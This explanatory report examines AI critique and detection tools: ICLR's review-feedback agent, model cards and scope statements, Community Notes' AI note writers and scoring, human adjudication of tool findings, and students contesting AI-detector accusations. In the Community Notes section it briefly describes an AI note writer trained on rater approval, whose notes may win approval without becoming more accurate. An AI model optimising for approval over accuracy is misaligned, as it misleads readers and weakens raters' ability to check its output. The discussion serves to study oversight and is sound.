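Neither the average change in scores before the authors' reply nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups, but that doesn't rule out an effect. About a third of the papers were in the control group for acceptance, and by a rough calculation the data fit anything from a negligible fall in the acceptance rate to a rise of about three percentage points, or nearly 350 papers. A rise would not necessarily be bad, because clearer reviews may help authors answer unfair criticism.

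The agent rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved it. This rule presumably prevented many false accusations, but it also meant that the agent seldom flagged the errors that matter most. Such errors do more harm than vague comments because they can get a good paper rejected.

The agent may also have had more authority than its design suggests. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. The paper reproduces one of the feedback emails, which came from the "ICLR Associate Program Chair" with the subject line "Feedback on your review". Reviewers knew that an LLM had written the suggestions and that they could ignore them, but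 a suggestion from someone who helps run the conference may not feel optional. The trial can't show how much the sender's name mattered, because it didn't test a different one.

The AAAI-26 conference gave its AI the broader job of reviewing the papers themselves, but the AI's reviews carried no scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors, reviewers and people who oversaw the process, with about 2,000 responses on AI reviews and 3,800 on human ones. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, and most thought AI reviews would be useful in future. Authors had mixed views about whether the AI had raised points that the human reviewers missed.

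Leaving the score out of an AI review stops a busy chair from averaging it with the human scores or using it to reject every paper below a cutoff, but the review can still influence people. A human reviewer who reads that a proof has a gap may lower her own score without checking the proof, so the AI review affects the decision through her score. A satisfaction survey can't detect this influence. Detecting it would require comparing these papers with ones whose human reviewers never saw an AI review, much as ICLR did.

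### Scope statements

The ICLR agent's designers could control how people used it because it ran inside a single conference. A company that sells a critique tool to thousands of customers usually can't, so it may have to rely on a written scope statement covering what the tool is for, what its makers tested it on, and where people should not use its findings.

The best-known template for such statements is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes its intended uses and users, as well as out-of-scope uses that people might easily try but shouldn't. One sample warning is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the card should also give the model's version, how its makers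 measured its performance, and who is responsible for it.

Model cards mainly serve people who build or regulate AI. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the cards may do less for people affected by a model's output. A student accused of cheating on the basis of an AI detector needs to know how often it is wrong about essays like hers, but she may not know that a card exists.

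A scope statement can also protect the maker more than anyone else. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a "Scope" field for problems that the maker cannot or will not fix, partly so that people don't report them. Its example is a model with no protections, for which "prompt injections are out of scope". This is useful to a developer choosing a model, but declaring false flags out of scope in a critique tool could leave users to deal with the tool's defects.

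A long list of exclusions also does not prove that anyone tested the tool. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes model cards that a language model drafts from a template, including the out-of-scope uses and possible misuse. An LLM can easily write a plausible warning about medical texts even if nobody has tried the tool on them. The warning may still be good advice, but readers should be able to tell whether a limit was measured or guessed.

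In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required something like a scope statement for COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Eric Loomis argued that using his score at sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written caution in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score.

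The caution to the judge must state that the company has kept its method secret, and that the scores rest on group data and can't identify a specific high-risk individual. It must also state that some studies have raised the question of whether the scores overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

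These cautions improve on a model card by reaching the judge in the same document as the score, but they contain no error rates. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions can't tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. The last caution is especially odd, because the judge learns from it that the makers designed the score for another purpose, yet the ruling still lets her consider the score.

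A better statement would be specific enough to change what someone does. The example below, with invented figures, is for an imaginary tool that checks encyclopedia citations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help editors choose which cited sentences to check first. |
| Tested domains | 1,300 sentences from English-language history and biography articles with freely available web sources. We have not tested medicine, law, other languages or scanned books. |
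| Error rates | The tool flagged 80% of the sentences that their sources did not support and wrongly flagged 4% of those that they did. If 5% of the sentences in your articles are unsupported, expect about half of the flags to be wrong. |
| Barred uses | Deleting a sentence without opening its source; rating or disciplining editors; triggering any automatic action. |
| Version | 2.3. Any change to the model, instructions or cutoff creates a new version, and these error rates no longer apply. |
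| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless we repeat the tests before then. |
| Owner | A named person with a contact address, who will explain or correct a disputed flag within 14 days. |

The entry on error rates gives the share of flags that may be wrong, because few editors will work out from "80%" and "4%" that it could be half. The version and expiry date are there because a tool can change without its users noticing, as Perspective did. The owner is listed so that people have someone to question, although a promise to explain a flag is worth little if nobody can enforce it.

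### Whether users obey

A scope statement works only if people follow it, and in several cases they have not. Turnitin warned against relying on its AI score alone, but some Washington State instructors did. The original model-card proposal included a sample card for Perspective's toxicity model, yet some researchers later used Perspective to measure things it was not built to detect. Courts have used COMPAS in sentencing hearings, although its makers designed it for other decisions.

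These cases show that people sometimes ignore scope statements, but not how often, because no court case or published paper results when someone reads that a tool is unsuitable and decides not to use it. A better test would randomly give some users a scope statement and others none, then ask both groups to handle cases that the statement excludes. It should also vary where the statement appears, because a warning next to a flag may well have more effect than one on a separate web page.

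Designers can sometimes prevent a prohibited use by making the software unable to do it. The imaginary citation checker could open the source beside every flag and provide no totals for individual editors. ICLR's agent had no means of changing reviewers' scores, so it didn't need a warning against doing so. But software can't prevent every misuse, because a manager who wants to discipline an editor can still count the flags by hand.

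In that case the statement can still help the editor, because she can show whoever hears her complaint that the tool's makers ruled out this use. Washington State's rule against relying on the detector alone helped in this way by giving the hearing boards a clear standard for deciding cases.

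## Human adjudication when findings conflict

Washington State's hearing boards acted as adjudicators with the power to uphold or reject a tool's finding, and they had a clear rule to apply. Many disputes about a flag have no such rule, and it may be unclear who should decide them.

### Three kinds of conflict

A tool's finding can conflict with its user's judgement, another tool's finding, or the account of the person the tool criticises. Each kind of conflict needs a different adjudicator, because different people stand to lose from a mistake.

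| Conflict | Who should decide | On what material | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool against user | The user, if others can easily undo the decision; otherwise a second person as well | The text and its source | To dismiss the flag without asking permission |
| Tool against tool | Someone who knows the subject and is responsible for neither tool | The text and the evidence behind each finding, without the tools' names | To accept either finding, reject both or leave the question open |
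| Tool against the person criticised | Someone who neither ran the tool nor made the accusation | Everything the accuser has, plus the person's own evidence | To cancel the finding and any penalty that followed from it |

An editor who thinks a flagged citation is fine can leave it alone, because the next editor can disagree with her. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug dose may not get a chance to correct a mistake, so a pharmacist should review the warning too.

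Two tools sometimes disagree only because they answered different questions. If a citation checker labels a sentence "not supported" and a fact-checker labels it "true", both may be right, in which case the editor needs a better source. When the findings are incompatible, as when Grok rated a claim true and Perplexity rated it false, a third model is a poor tie-breaker because it may make the same mistake as one of them. A person should decide, which is also how the Epistemic Suite handles conflicts between its lenses.

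The stakes are most unequal when the tool criticises a person. An instructor who brings a mistaken case against a student loses some time, but the student may lose her degree. An adjudicator who can only add a note to her file can therefore do little to help her.

### How Community Notes decides

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but human raters still decide which notes the public sees. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* as a way to publish notes faster without losing the public's trust.

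If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. Instead, X fits a model that predicts every rating, with "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is in general. The rater factor is the rater's position on a scale that the software infers from past ratings, and in practice that scale roughly matches the political left-right spectrum. The note factor measures which side the note appeals to. The note intercept measures the approval that raters' generosity and viewpoints don't explain.

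Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and every rater has a factor of +1 or −1. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a note factor of 0.5 (or −0.5) accounts for every rating, and the intercept is 0. If both sides rate the note 1, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the intercept must be close to 0.5.

A note is harder to interpret when only one side has rated it and everyone gave it a 1. The raters may like it because it is good or because it suits their politics. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the fitting procedure penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it attributes most of the approval to politics. In this example the intercept would be only about 0.08, however many people on that side approved. A high intercept therefore normally requires approval from both sides.

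The core threshold for publishing a note is an intercept of 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), although X has since made the scoring more complicated. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, describes a filter that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings, according to a paper by X's own Community Notes team, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

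People can still game the system. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that raters with a factor near zero look like neutral evaluators, whose ratings affect a note's score most. But someone who rates at random will also end up near zero. Organised groups can also try to vote a note down. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel owner who asked his more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of his posts as unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later, though other raters may have contributed.

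### A field test of AI notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model gathered evidence from the web and from X. Another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined to write notes on 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and on 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings.

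About 18.0% of the human writers' notes reached the public, compared with 13.1% of the AI's, but the AI was at a disadvantage. It could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). The scoring model pulls a note's intercept towards zero when it has few ratings, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

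Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and the difference was similar among left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters it was about 0.01. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again had slightly higher helpfulness scores, but they were not significantly more likely to qualify for publication.

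Raters credited the AI with better sources and less biased language, but not with fewer mistakes. When they had reservations about a note, they tagged it "incorrect" about equally often whether the AI or a person had written it (24.0% and 22.6%). They tagged the AI's notes as unnecessary more often than human notes (36.6% and 25.7%), in many cases because the AI had corrected a joke.

The AI's advantage may therefore lie largely in presentation. Community Notes could be vulnerable to this because raters judge whether a note is helpful and may never open its sources. Some evidence suggests that helpful notes also tend to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in which 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, so it can't show whether raters would catch a well-written AI note that is wrong.

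The R Street Institute found that, across the whole platform, 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes reached the public between September 2025 and March 2026. This is compatible with Li and Bakker's result because they compared notes on the same posts. Across the platform, AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including ones that hardly anyone sees.

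### Whether the raters can keep up

AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. AI accounts wrote 0.2% of all notes on X's Community Notes in September 2025 and 12.7% in March 2026. By June, a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team was proposing 41% of them. If there are too few raters, good notes will go unpublished, whether people or AI wrote them. In June, 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than ten ratings.

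So far, AI notes seem to have been a fairly good use of raters' time. Miller and colleagues report that X's AI writer produced 52% of the published notes in June while using 22% of the ratings. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each published AI note and 908 for each published human one. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the AI's efficiency, because it concentrates on posts that are likely to get a published note. Still, the number of notes published each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, which is a large benefit if the notes are accurate.

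X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day, so that raters aren't overloaded. The limit depends on the writer's score, which is the number of its notes that were published minus the number that raters rejected, divided by the total. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. X's own AI writer also deletes its notes when the early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves effort, but it replaces the raters' decision with a forecast of their decision. The harm is probably small, because the writer can withdraw only its own notes.

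X trains its note writer on what raters found helpful in the past, so it learns to write notes that raters will approve. Its notes can then gain more approval without becoming more accurate, and approval gradually becomes weaker evidence that a note is right. Raters would need some other check on accuracy, such as experts who regularly examine a random sample of published notes.

Indicator complained in May 2026 that power over the notes was increasingly "in the hands of a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By June, X owned the largest AI writer. Raters can reject any note the writer proposes, but it has considerable influence over which posts they consider.

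### What a human in the process adds

Many laws and company policies rely on a person to catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. He argued that a nominal overseer can make matters worse, because the government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it.

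Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combinations did better at creating something than at choosing between options, which is what ruling on a flag requires. They tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people were more skilled than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more skilled.

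Those experiments mostly predate today's language models, but newer evidence isn't much more encouraging. In Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiment, people who consulted a chatbot followed about four-fifths of its wrong answers. Since February 2026, X has also had an AI draft notes and revise them in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes and found that the suggestions improved them. Yet only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone.

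Much of that gap may have little to do with teamwork. The collaborative notes had a median of only five raters, and about three-quarters of the posts they addressed had attracted no other note, perhaps because those posts were harder to check. Revision made the shortage of raters worse, because only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports more hopeful results. It describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code. To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it. CriticGPT caught many bugs but also invented some. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They also wrote more thorough reviews than contractors who worked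 without it.

The contractors probably succeeded because they could check each criticism on its own. When CriticGPT reported a bug in a particular line, they could read the line and delete the criticism if the bug wasn't there. An overall score for the program would have given them much less to check. OpenAI was testing its own product on fairly short pieces of code, so the result may not carry over to large programs or to prose.

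### A test for rubber-stamping

Suppose an adjudicator at a journal upholds 97% of a tool's flags. To check whether this means at most 3% of the flags are wrong, his manager slips 50 flags she knows are false into his queue. He upholds 35 of them.

He has caught only 30% of the false flags. If he does equally badly with the tool's real mistakes, the 3% of flags that he rejects could come from a group of false flags more than three times as large:

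largest possible share of false flags = share of all flags he rejects / share of false flags he catches

This gives 3% / 30%, or 10%. The true share could be lower, because some of the flags he rejected may have been correct. But the tool's real mistakes may be more convincing than the ones the manager made up, and the result depends heavily on how many of them he catches:

| Share of false flags he upholds | Largest possible share of flags that are false |
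|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 70% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 60% |

In the last row, the adjudicator upholds 97% of the flags, even though more than half could be false. The 97% is therefore weak evidence about the tool until somebody has measured the adjudicator. Fifty flags are enough for only a rough measurement, since his true rate of upholding flags like these could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

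The manager should also include some flags that she knows to be correct, because an adjudicator who rejected every flag would catch all the false ones. She has to remove the planted false flags before anyone acts on them. It is fairer to tell adjudicators that some flags are tests, without saying which. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff watch.

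### Helping adjudicators disagree

An adjudicator who fails this test may only need better working conditions. One remedy is to have him judge the text before seeing the tool's finding. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Taken together, the three methods reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation, but participants liked them less.

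When a flag points to one sentence, asking the adjudicator about only that sentence reveals that it was flagged. The journal could instead mix it with several unflagged sentences and ask the adjudicator to assess them all. This takes longer, so the journal might do it only for a random sample of flags or for flags with serious consequences.

Adjudicators should also record their reasons, including when they uphold a flag. If only rejections require an explanation, upholding a flag becomes the easy choice. A good reason cites the passage that settled the matter, so that others can check it. An LLM can easily write a plausible reason for an adjudicator, so the journal still needs test cases.

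The adjudicator also needs enough time. The tool in the earlier example produced 780 flags from 10,000 documents. An editor with two eight-hour days to review them has about 74 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open a source and find the right page. If the institution can't give the editor more time, it should ask for fewer flags.

Finally, the adjudicator must be able to overrule the tool without being penalised. X's experience suggests that penalising disagreement can discourage dissent. In September 2022 it began to score contributors by how often their ratings agreed with the eventual outcome, and it required new contributors to reach a certain score before writing notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the smaller political camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre.

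Other changes may explain part of this shift, since X got a new owner that autumn and began showing notes to the general public. But people who were already active when the rule came in shifted more than those who joined later, which fits the idea that the rule put pressure on them. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if they regularly disagree with the majority. An employer could likewise judge adjudicators by their results on test cases rather than by how often they agree with the tool.

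### When the tool is better than its adjudicators

None of these remedies will help much if the tool is better at the task, since an adjudicator who often overrules it will usually be wrong. But the adjudicator may still have information the tool lacks. The raters on X could recognise a joke, though the AI usually cited better sources. A student's instructor may have watched her write the essay. An institution could let adjudicators overrule a strong tool when they can name a fact of this kind, and require a second opinion when they merely feel that the tool is wrong. It should then have experts check a sample of both the overruled and the upheld flags. If most of the overruled flags were correct, adjudicators need less freedom to reject flags of that kind.

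Even experts can't always check a tool's findings, because the tool may be better at the task than they are. The institution can then ask for findings in a form that people can verify even if they couldn't have produced them, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

### Findings that anyone can check

Mathematics has the strongest version of this. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. The checker is far simpler than a language model, and anyone can run it.

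In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on ten longstanding problems. Quartz (2026) reports that a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs accompanied the announcement, and that the proofs contained no "sorry", the marker used in Lean for an unproved step. According to OpenAI's statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model found the arguments, helped people write them up and translated them into Lean.

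A sceptic can run the checker without trusting the model or OpenAI, so it matters much less than it normally would that the model certified its own work.

People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem. If a definition accidentally describes an object that cannot exist, any claim about "all such objects" is trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof of it. Reading the definitions and the final statement is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* also leaves experts to judge whether a result is new and important.

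Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to judge the argument themselves. When OpenAI released proof attempts for ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

Few other subjects allow anything as conclusive. Programmers can prove that software meets a specification, but someone has to write the specification correctly. Anyone can repeat a calculation, which is why authors could answer statcheck so easily. Checking whether a quotation appears in a source is also easy, but deciding whether the source supports the claim takes judgement. No program can settle whether a student cheated or a joke needs a correction.

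Even in these subjects, a tool can often make a particular fault easy to verify. A critique tool can supply an input that makes a large program crash, though proving that such a program has no bugs would be very hard. It can also point to two sentences in a biography that give different birth dates, though it can't show that a biography is free of errors. The adjudicator can confirm either fault without being as good as the tool, so designers should ask for this kind of evidence wherever the subject allows it.

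## The right to contest a finding

Checkable evidence is of little use unless someone asks for a check, and often only the person the tool has criticised has a reason to ask. Contestability is that person's practical ability to challenge the finding and have it reversed.

Designers may think about contestability less than about other safeguards. Australia's voluntary AI principles call for a "timely process" through which people can challenge an AI system that significantly affects them. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at the country's national science agency about those principles. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the interviews, and contestability in only 8.

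### What an accused person needs

A student accused of using AI needs to hear about the accusation before anyone punishes her for it. Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* describes Emily, who learned by email that her markers had given her a zero and recorded an offence. She did not know how to object until her mother found a lawyer.

The notice should identify the suspect passage and the rule the student is accused of breaking. "Using AI" is too vague, because one lecturer may ban a grammar checker that another allows. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, expects universities to explain the suspected breach in writing and hand over all relevant evidence, including detector reports. The OIA's *Casework note* also puts the burden of proof on the university, so the student does not have to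 prove her innocence.

She should also know the tool's version and its error rate on work like hers. Without the version, nobody can repeat the test after the vendor updates the software. Solicitors Journal's *AI in universities* advises accused students to request the full report and to ask how the software produced the score and whether a person reviewed it.

The people who decide a case should not have already relied on the tool. An article on Newcastle University's blog argues that an initial AI flag can bias every later investigator who knows about it. A panel will almost certainly learn why the student is there, but it can include people who played no part in the accusation.

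Deadlines should bind the institution as well as the student. In one OIA case, a student said the long delay before an oral exam had affected their memory of the work they had handed in.

The result of a successful challenge must also reach everyone who received the original finding, such as an employer or another university. A ninth-grade pupil in Hamburg asked the city's administrative court to suspend a finding that he had tried to cheat and to stop his school from telling others about it. The Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (2025) refused the request while the main case was open. A pupil who later wins such a case may have to find out for himself who heard the accusation.

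Even a student who gets all of this may have nothing to rebut if the only evidence is a score. Unlike a plagiarism report or a statcheck calculation, an AI score contains no step she can show to be wrong. The tool's false positive rate doesn't help her much, because it shows that some honest students get flagged but not that she is one of them.

The score may not prove the university's case either. Many panels decide on the balance of probabilities, so they should find against a student only if she more likely than not broke the rule. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of honest ones. If 5% of the essays in a class are AI-written, about 81% of the flagged essays will be AI-written. If only 1% are AI-written, the figure falls to about 45%, and the same flag no longer meets the standard. The panel rarely knows what share of the class's essays are AI-written. Counsel, a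 magazine for barristers, also warns that opaque scores are hard to reconcile with this standard of proof.

### Four levels of challenge

A student can find a flaw in a detector without showing that it was wrong about her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates four claims she might be able to prove and ranks them by how strongly they support reversing the decision.

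Challenges to a finding hold decision makers to their own standards. A school, for example, wants to penalise students who cheated and nobody else. It can't observe cheating directly, so it has to accept some risk of error. It should act only when p(x) > τ, where x is the measured features of an essay, p(x) is the true probability of cheating given those features, and τ is the school's cutoff. In practice it relies on a model's estimate of p, and it may also have recorded x wrongly.

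| Level, strongest first | What the student shows | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about what happened: she did not cheat | Drafts, notes or a version history |
| Epistemic contestability | The measured features don't justify the decision at the school's own cutoff | Wrong input data; equally good models that disagree |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The tool makes an unjustified decision about some very similar essay | An explanation of which small change would reverse the result |
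| Local inaccuracy | The tool's probability is wrong for some very similar essay, though its decision may be right | An explanation of which features raise or lower the score |

Explanations of how a model works reach only the lower two levels. Suppose an explanation shows that a detector would have cleared a student's essay if she had written "also" instead of "moreover" in one sentence. If one word should make no difference to the result, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be clearing the edited version rather than flagging the original. The inconsistency is a good reason to look further, but it isn't enough to reverse the decision.

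Other explanations reveal even less. LIME, a common method, estimates how much each feature pushes a score up or down for cases similar to the one being explained. If it showed that spelling mistakes make an essay look more like AI, the student could reasonably suspect that some of the detector's probabilities are wrong. But the detector might still classify every essay correctly, since a wrong probability can fall on the correct side of the cutoff.

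She would have a stronger case if the tool had examined the wrong text, for instance because her instructor uploaded another student's file. She could then ask for a new result on her own text.

Disagreement between models can also support a stronger challenge. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers from which a model starts, can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular essay. Suppose a developer trains ten such models, and six flag the essay while four clear it. Either the six or the four are wrong about what the essay's measured features justify, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Unless the university can explain why its model is better than the others, it has little basis for a confident accusation.

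Agreement among the models doesn't prove them right. If all ten agree, the minimum chance of error is zero, but the actual chance may be higher because they may share a mistake. The argument also requires choosing the models without looking at their results for this essay, so a student who tries detectors until one clears her has shown very little.

Drafts and notes add information that the detector never had. The detector's result may be the best anyone could do with the finished text alone and still be wrong about the student. Freiesleben and colleagues call such material "overruling evidence" and consider it the closest most people can get to showing what happened. Many honest students won't have kept any, though, so a university shouldn't treat missing drafts as proof of guilt.

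### Students who challenged the finding

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, which had given the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university required him to attend a plagiarism workshop and refused his request for an appeal two days after he made it.

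Newby's professor had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but the office stated in its notice that the professor had found Newby responsible. The professor told Newby in an email that the system seemed to treat him as responsible unless he contested the claim again.

*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a state trial court ruling, annulled Adelphi's finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record. The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the university had ignored the two other detectors, and that it had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice. The official who issued the finding had also been in charge of the appeal.

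Adelphi's code required a finding to rest on most of the relevant evidence. In court, though, Newby had to show that the university had acted arbitrarily or broken its rules. The judge did not rule on whether he had used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that a court had found he did not. She also did not find that the two detectors whose results supported him were as accurate as Turnitin's. Those results counted because the university had ignored them, but they would have been weak evidence of who wrote the essay.

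Haishan Yang, a doctoral student expelled by the University of Minnesota, lost in state and federal court. The university accused him of using AI, which was prohibited, in an eight-hour exam in August 2024. According to TechSpot, the evidence included concerns from four graders and a comparison with answers from ChatGPT. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Minnesota Court of Appeals found substantial evidence for the university's decision. Under that test, a student must do more than show that the evidence could support another conclusion. A federal court had already upheld the university's disciplinary process in a separate lawsuit (LCW, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, 2025).

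German courts have given detectors some weight. A university refused someone a place on a master's course because it suspected AI had written their essay, and in 2024 a Munich court rejected their urgent application for admission. According to Verwaltungsgericht München's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024), the university bears the burden of proof, but it can establish an initial case with detection software and an independent review by professors experienced in such checks. The applicant then has to cast doubt on that case. This seems a reasonable compromise if the professors judge the essay independently, which is hard once they know the detector's score.

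The OIA takes a broader view of fair procedure than the American courts do. In July 2025 it published a group of case summaries, including *AI and academic misconduct*, which concerns an autistic student. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes another, about a postgraduate whose references looked suspicious. The OIA expects the university to prove its case in all of these disputes.

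| Student | Evidence for the finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report; comparison with other essays, without sharing all the evidence | Complaint upheld; the university reconsidered and found no misconduct |
| International student, coursework | Turnitin flag, then an oral exam with no evidence shared beforehand | Complaint upheld; OIA recommended a fresh decision |
| International student, module assignment | Turnitin flag, then an oral exam | Partly upheld; OIA recommended a fresh decision but considered a finding of collusion reasonable |
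| Postgraduate | Turnitin flag; apparently invented references | University agreed to decide again |
| Student with a dissertation | The student's own admission of AI use in an oral exam | Complaint rejected |

The universities had dismissed the first three students' appeals before the OIA looked at their cases. In one case, the OIA found that the university had rejected the appeal without responding meaningfully to the student's concerns.

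In the partly upheld case, the student was not a native English speaker and told the examiners about looking up synonyms on Google. The university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA could correct the mistake because it had the full transcript. It also criticised the university for not considering the student's notes and drafts, or whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

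An oral exam can reveal that a student doesn't understand the work, but it is not a complete safeguard. Students forget things, and a panel that already suspects someone may mistake an innocent answer for an admission.

Students can also rely too readily on detectors. An MBA student complained, based on an AI detector's result, that the university had used AI to write feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA rejected the complaint.

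### What European law offers

The EU has three sets of rules that could help someone contest a critique tool's finding. All of them leave large gaps.

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a credit score that a third party relied on heavily. When a company makes a significant, solely automated decision under a contract or with the person's explicit consent, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. But it sets no deadline for a challenge and no criteria for when one should succeed.

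Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right should include access to the data used, a chance to submit new evidence, information about disagreement between models, and limited access to test the model on other inputs. This list goes well beyond what the text plainly requires. They acknowledge that companies may object to the cost and the risk to trade secrets, but reply that the right could otherwise become meaningless. Test access is a particular problem for AI detectors, because cheating students could use it to edit their essays until they passed. A university could reduce the risk by allowing tests only on an essay already in dispute.

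In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would list when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal would keep the right to contest in Article 22(3) but make it easier for companies to automate decisions.

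Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if an organisation based it on certain "high-risk" AI systems. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reverse the decision if the explanation is poor. The high-risk list includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. This may cover a detector used in an exam, but it less clearly covers one used on an essay written at home. A vendor might also claim an exemption for software that only does preparatory work for a human assessment.

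Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. But the AI part of the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the right may be hard to use before then.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most developed appeal procedure, but it covers only online platforms. Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain free of charge after a platform removes or restricts a post or suspends an account. The platform cannot decide the complaint solely by automated means. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent certified body, usually free or for a small fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. But the decision isn't binding, so the platform can refuse to restore the post.

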